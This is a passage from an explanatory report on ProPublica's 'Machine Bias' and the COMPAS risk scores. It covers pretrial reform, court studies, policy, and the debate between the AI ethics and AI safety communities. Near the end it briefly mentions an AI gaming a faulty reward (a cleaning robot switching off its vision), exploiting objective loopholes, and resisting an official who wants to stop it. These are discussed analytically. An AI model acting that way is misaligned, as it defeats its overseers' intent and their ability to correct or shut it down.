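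The institute recalled hearing objections from civil rights organizations, researchers and people affected by the system "about three years ago", or around 2017. "Machine Bias" may have influenced those critics, but the institute did not cite ProPublica, and its account does not show that the article influenced them.

Its longer paper, *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), does not cite ProPublica in any of its 33 endnotes. Several of the paper's arguments would apply even to a tool with no racial disparity, as would Narayanan's objection to detention based on prediction. Most tools count any missed court date as a failure, although only 3 percent of people released on felony charges miss court and are still missing a year later. Violent crime is also too rare to predict well. More than nine in ten of the people the Public Safety Assessment flagged for possible violence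 were not arrested for a violent offense while awaiting trial.

The paper does, however, compare false positive rates by race, as ProPublica famously did. It cites a study of 175,000 people arrested in New York City, which estimated that a hypothetical tool would have false positive rates of 23 percent for Black defendants, 17 percent for Hispanic defendants and 10 percent for white defendants. This is consistent with ProPublica having influenced the debate, although its reporters had taken the method from earlier research.

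*Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible*, an opinion article in Law360, credits ProPublica's 2016 investigation with triggering a "huge wave of interest in algorithms" and says a second wave of academic studies followed. But criticisms of COMPAS do not automatically apply to other tools. A reply in Law360 to the director of the American Bail Coalition, which represents the bail industry, pointed out that the most widely used pretrial tools have been public for years. Many of them also leave out factors such as ZIP code, education and home ownership.

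### California's Proposition 25

In 2018, California legislators passed Senate Bill 10, which would have replaced cash bail with mandatory risk assessment. The bail industry funded a referendum, Proposition 25, which put the law on hold until voters decided in November 2020 whether to keep it. The bail industry, criminal defense attorneys and some civil liberties advocates had fought the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020), while two successive governors supported it.

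Human Rights Watch (2020), which did not cite ProPublica, opposed both cash bail and Proposition 25. It argued that risk assessment tools would reproduce the racial bias in criminal records, and that whoever controlled the cutoffs could change them to jail as many people as they wanted. It objected just as strongly to parts of the law unrelated to algorithms, which would give judges broad powers to detain people with no chance of release and give probation departments more money and authority.

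The official arguments in the California Secretary of State's voter guide to Prop 25 do not cite "Machine Bias". Opponents, including the president of the state NAACP, alleged that "computer-based profiling" discriminated against minorities. They also warned of more crime, higher costs and slower courts. Supporters replied that judges, not algorithms, would make the decisions, and that the law provided for public review to eliminate bias.

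One voter guide, *CA Prop 25* by the Bay Area policy nonprofit SPUR, cited "Machine Bias" and recommended a yes vote. It repeated ProPublica's finding on false positives and its report that only 20 percent of people predicted to commit violent crimes did so. SPUR acknowledged that the new system could increase both detention and racial disparities, but thought it more practical to amend the law than to keep cash bail and hope that legislators would try again.

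About 56 percent of voters rejected the measure, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). The no campaign included both people who wanted fewer defendants in jail and people who feared that too many would go free, so the result does not show how many of these voters objected to algorithms. Several reform groups had supported the bill until late amendments gave judges more power to detain people. Counties could still use risk tools after the vote, and four used COMPAS, according to the Pretrial Justice Institute's November 2020 paper.

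### How judges used the scores in Kentucky

If courts abandon risk tools, judges still have to predict what defendants will do. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, cites recent research finding that risk tools are, on balance, more accurate and less biased than unstructured professional judgment. But better predictions do not necessarily produce better decisions, and Kentucky's experience helps explain why.

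Kentucky has used pretrial risk assessment since 1976. In 2011 its tool had 12 questions worth up to 24 points. For example, a pending case added seven points, and having no verified local address added two. Judges saw only whether a defendant was low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more). In the months before June 2011, about 90 percent of cases received a low or moderate rating, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases.

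That June, legislators recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The economist Alex Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, whom the recommendation covered, with those just above it. McKay (2025) reported in *Who decides?* that release without money bail became 50 percent more common just below the cutoff and did not change just above it. The scoring formula had stayed the same, so better predictions could not explain the difference. Albright concluded that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face if a released defendant committed a crime, because legislators would share it.

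In the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson described in The Intercept (2020). By early 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. SPUR, citing the same research, noted that judges in mostly white counties released more people than judges in racially mixed areas. Because judges respond differently to a statewide tool, it can contribute to unequal outcomes even if it treats individuals consistently.

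*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) tested more directly whether scores improve decisions, using a randomized trial that compared cases in which a judge received a pretrial tool's recommendations with cases in which the judge did not. The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score alone or with a large language model would have made them less accurate. These results weaken the case for the tools but also suggest that removing the scores alone would not improve judges' decisions. A wider review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concluded that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

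### Where COMPAS remained in use

In December 2016, Broward County officials told Angwin and Larson that they had not changed how they used COMPAS after "Machine Bias" or after the mathematical research that followed it. Northpointe declined to comment on that research.

COMPAS was still in use a decade after the article. In a draft study from January 2026, Severson described how the main jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses it to assign people to housing and security levels. Trained staff complete the assessment within 72 hours of admission, so people who leave quickly never receive a score. The jail does not use COMPAS to decide whom to release. Staff may override its recommendation for any of 14 approved reasons, and did so in about 5 percent of cases.

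Severson tested whether a jail's COMPAS classifications predicted misconduct in custody, using 40,170 bookings from 2021 to 2024. The study was designed to compare results by age and sex, but not by race. Severson also describes COMPAS as one of the most widely adopted tools in corrections and says hundreds of jurisdictions use it for pretrial, sentencing or prison decisions. The sources cited for these claims are from 2009 and 2019, so they cannot show how many courts still use the scores.

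### From a cited example to rules for AI

A White House report cited ProPublica's findings within five months of their publication. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), issued by the National Science and Technology Council in October, described apparently biased risk tools as "a commonly cited example" at the public workshops held for the report. It called the ProPublica article "extensively researched" and summarized it as evidence that a commercial tool generated racially biased scores. The passage does not mention that Northpointe and other researchers had disputed this conclusion.

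The council used the example to illustrate a broader concern about justice, fairness and accountability. It warned that incomplete or biased data can cause AI to worsen existing bias, and reported that workshop speakers had called for more transparency when governments use AI. The White House had already raised similar concerns in reports on big data in May 2014 and early May 2016, before "Machine Bias" appeared.

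In April 2019, the Partnership on AI, a group of nonprofits and technology companies, cautioned against using risk assessment tools. Its reasons included bias in the data and the predictions, and doubts about the tools' validity. VentureBeat reported that the group was responding to California's Senate Bill 10 and the federal First Step Act.

In 2019, California legislators also passed Senate Bill 36, a compromise that requires pretrial tools to be reviewed for bias every three years. The state's Judicial Council must publish the findings and send them to the legislature and the governor, according to Courthouse News. Legislators were responding to civil rights advocates' opposition to the tools, so ProPublica's influence on the law, if any, was probably indirect.

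The European Union went further in its AI Act of 2024, which bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban took effect in February 2025. It does not cover systems that help people assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. The Act does not mention ProPublica or COMPAS.

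## The argument over what counts as AI harm, 2016 to 2026

Researchers argued over which harms from AI deserved the most attention. The AI ethics community concentrates on harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, while the AI safety community concentrates on severe harms from highly capable systems, including loss of human control. Some people cite criminal justice scores such as COMPAS as proof that AI already hurts people, and argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts from that harm. Others see the scores as a small, early case of the same problem that could one day cause a catastrophe.

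### The charge of distraction

The charge that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms is about as old as "Machine Bias". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to a 2016 *Nature* commentary by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. It became more prominent after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes their view.

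*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) lists criminal justice first among the fields where biased systems already operate, and contrasts the harm they do with speculation about rights for robots. The same contrast is thus now used against speculation about robot rights as well as about extinction.

Critics argue that speculation about AI causing extinction does damage. In a 2024 blog post, summarized in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), David Thorstad argued that technology companies use talk of extinction to look responsible and so escape pressure over the harms they cause now, and that politicians use it to draw attention away from their own failures. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports the ethics community's complaint that the safety community has been better at recruiting students, placing sympathizers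 in influential jobs and shaping governments' responses, while people who spent their careers warning about algorithmic harms struggled to get funding.

The COMPAS case can support this argument's claim that AI does harm today, but not its claim that concern about extinction takes money or attention away from that harm. The evidence of harm is also incomplete, because ProPublica found unequal errors in Broward County's scores but little sign that the scores lengthened detention. Paul Zilly's sentence in Wisconsin is a clearer example of harm, though the judge later reduced it.

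### Severity, reversibility and attention

People worried about catastrophe reply that the likelihood and size of a harm matter as well as its date. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hoes and Gilardi also cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. A 5 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 400 million lives, so even a much smaller chance would imply a very large expected loss.

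This reply is stronger because extinction is irreversible. A judge can shorten a sentence and a county can stop using a score, although nobody can give back time already served. After an extinction, nobody would be left to correct anything. The reply is weaker on probability. ProPublica counted the score's errors from court and jail records, whereas the 5 percent is an opinion about an event with no precedent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much weight such an opinion deserves when the possible harm is extinction.

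In the influential June 2016 safety paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought that discussing superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation, and proposed experiments on ordinary machine learning systems instead. They were most concerned about systems that directly control equipment such as industrial machinery, because people cannot always correct the harm. They wrote that systems that only give people a recommendation "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm".

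ProPublica had described a system of that second kind a month earlier. Amodei and colleagues gave speech systems as their example, not court scores, and a judge can overrule a score. But how much harm a recommendation can do depends on the power of the person who receives it. A recommendation to a judge can contribute to a prison term, and a judge who cannot see how the formula weighs its factors may not know when to overrule it.

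The safety community also answers that attention is not a fixed quantity. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that one worry sometimes crowds out another but argues that people should generally assume it does not. This is more plausible for worry than for money. Someone who reads about one danger of AI may become more alert to others, but a foundation that funds work on one danger has less money left for the rest.

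### Testing the charge on the public

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether messages about extinction make people care less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

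They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different content in a similar tone. In the first experiment, the researchers then asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they asked how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be, and in the third they asked all three questions.

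The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted *p*-values account for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
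| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

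If the headlines had distracted people, the changes would be negative. The only negative change is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce that fall. Its unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the second experiment's.

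Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harm would be a catastrophe for humanity. This suggests that the argument from severity had not persuaded them, or that a ten-point scale cannot capture so large a difference.

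In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The LessWrong post went further and took the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments measured people's opinions after they had read five headlines. They are good evidence that warnings about extinction do not make the public indifferent to bias, but they did not test whether the warnings divert grants, recruits and regulators' time, which the ethics community also complains about.

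### COMPAS in *The Alignment Problem*

The writer Brian Christian linked research on fairness with research on long-term safety. He began working full-time on his book *The Alignment Problem* in 2016, and he recalled on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the ProPublica report and *Concrete Problems* had both come out around that summer (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*). He had a hunch that the two fields were "part of the same project", because both try to make machine learning systems do what people want. He thought this applied equally to a parole formula with six parameters and a language model with 100 billion. About half of the people he asked agreed, including Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*.

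*The Alignment Problem* came out in 2020. It describes the problem as how to ensure that models "capture our norms and values", understand what people mean and do what they want (quoted in Grabb, 2024, a review with the same title). The chapter on fairness traces the history of risk scores from a 1927 attempt in Illinois to predict parole violations, through the 1960s and 1970s, to the recent backlash.

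Shah's (2020) summary of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, written for readers interested in AI safety, lists the COMPAS controversy among the book's examples of present-day problems, along with a photo system that labeled Black people as gorillas and a boat-racing game with a faulty reward. According to Shah, the COMPAS story leads up to the proofs that the competing standards of fairness conflict. A reader commenting on *Book review the alignment problem by Brian Christian* recalled that the book presents the critics of COMPAS first and the case in its favor some pages later.

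On the podcast Tech Refactored, Christian cited pretrial and parole scores in arguing that the alignment problem is "very much already here". He sees present harms as a reason to take distant ones seriously, whereas people who call that concern a distraction see present harms as a reason to stop discussing distant ones.

### How well the analogy fits

*Concrete Problems* is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behavior resulting from poor design. They wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness, and they listed discrimination among the related problems where they expected useful overlap with their own work. They sorted accidents by cause, and two of those causes resemble criticisms of COMPAS.

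"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists a badly chosen objective as one cause of accidents. Its example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, and so switches off its own vision. People who build risk scores face a milder version of this problem, because they want to predict crime but have records of arrests. Suppose that 40 percent of the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and that the police arrest three quarters of the offenders in the first group and half in the second. The arrest rates will be 30 percent for the first group and 20 percent for the second. A formula that predicts arrests accurately will then rate the first group as riskier, although both groups offend at the same rate.

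The other cause is distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. The Wisconsin Supreme Court raised a similar concern when it warned that nobody had validated COMPAS for the state. Christian's best example of the link between fairness and safety is also a case of distributional shift. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road. Christian said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the car's software kept switching between classifying her as a cyclist and as a pedestrian, and that as far as he knew its training data included no jaywalkers. He compared this with image recognition that fails on women of color because the training data contains too few of them.

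The analogy works less well for the dispute that made COMPAS famous. Even with complete records of crime, an imperfect score could not meet both standards of fairness if the groups offended at different rates. The resulting disparity would not be an accident in the sense of *Concrete Problems*, since the system could be doing what its designers intended. People would still disagree about which disparity to accept, and a system that followed instructions perfectly would carry out its owners' choice.

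Robert Wiblin, the podcast's host, raised a version of this objection when Christian called climate change an alignment problem. Wiblin said that everyone can see the pursuit of profit is damaging the climate, but it continues because some groups benefit and the rest are losing the political fight. Christian called the point "totally fair". He said that he had planned a tenth chapter but ran out of time and space, and that he was very interested in how to combine the preferences of people who want different things. Social choice theory studies this problem, and the dispute over COMPAS is closer to one of its results than to the cleaning robot example. Kenneth Arrow showed in the mid-twentieth century that no voting method can meet every reasonable requirement at once.

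COMPAS also differs from the systems that most worry the safety community in that it takes no actions. It cannot exploit loopholes in its objective, as the robot does, or resist an official who wants to stop using it. Christian worries about models powerful enough to make the world fit their simplifications, as when a car that does not recognize jaywalkers kills them. Risk scores might have a similar effect if jail time made people more likely to be rearrested, but only through the decisions of judges, who can refuse to follow the score.

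Christian could reply that his definition already includes conflicts of values, since nobody can build "our" norms into a system before deciding whose norms they are. That is a reasonable use of the word "alignment", but it makes the shared problem largely political. Evidence that engineers can make an AI agent obey its instructions would then be of little help in judging whether a county can agree on a fair way to decide who stays in jail.

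### How far the two communities work together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often researchers in the two fields collaborate. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences, including FAccT, between 2020 and 2025. Of the selected papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

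Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration across the divide counts once in the total but lowers both communities' rates. If authors ignored the divide, about half of all collaborations would cross it.

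The figures probably overstate how separate the fields are. The three percentages fit together exactly if the study counted only pairs in which each author belonged to one side or the other. Yet 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, and these authors do the most to connect the fields. The study must then have left them out or assigned each of them to a side.

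Other results point to a real but smaller gap. Within five co-authorship links, a safety researcher can reach 16.9 percent of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They also stress that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the communities. The share was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from the structure of the whole network rather than from the divide.

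Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship and deliberately did not count citations, so their results don't show who reads whom. They acknowledge that ideas may spread between the fields without joint papers. They suggest that two complaints keep the communities apart. One is the charge of distraction, and the other is engineers' complaint that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. The second complaint does not fit the research on COMPAS, which produced exact definitions and proofs within months. Narayanan objects that this research became too technical.

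Roytburg and Miller believe that the divide has spread to policy, though their data covers only conference papers. They write that major international reports on AI safety concentrate on control and existential risk while "largely neglecting" bias and fairness. They cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, whose contributors include Narayanan.
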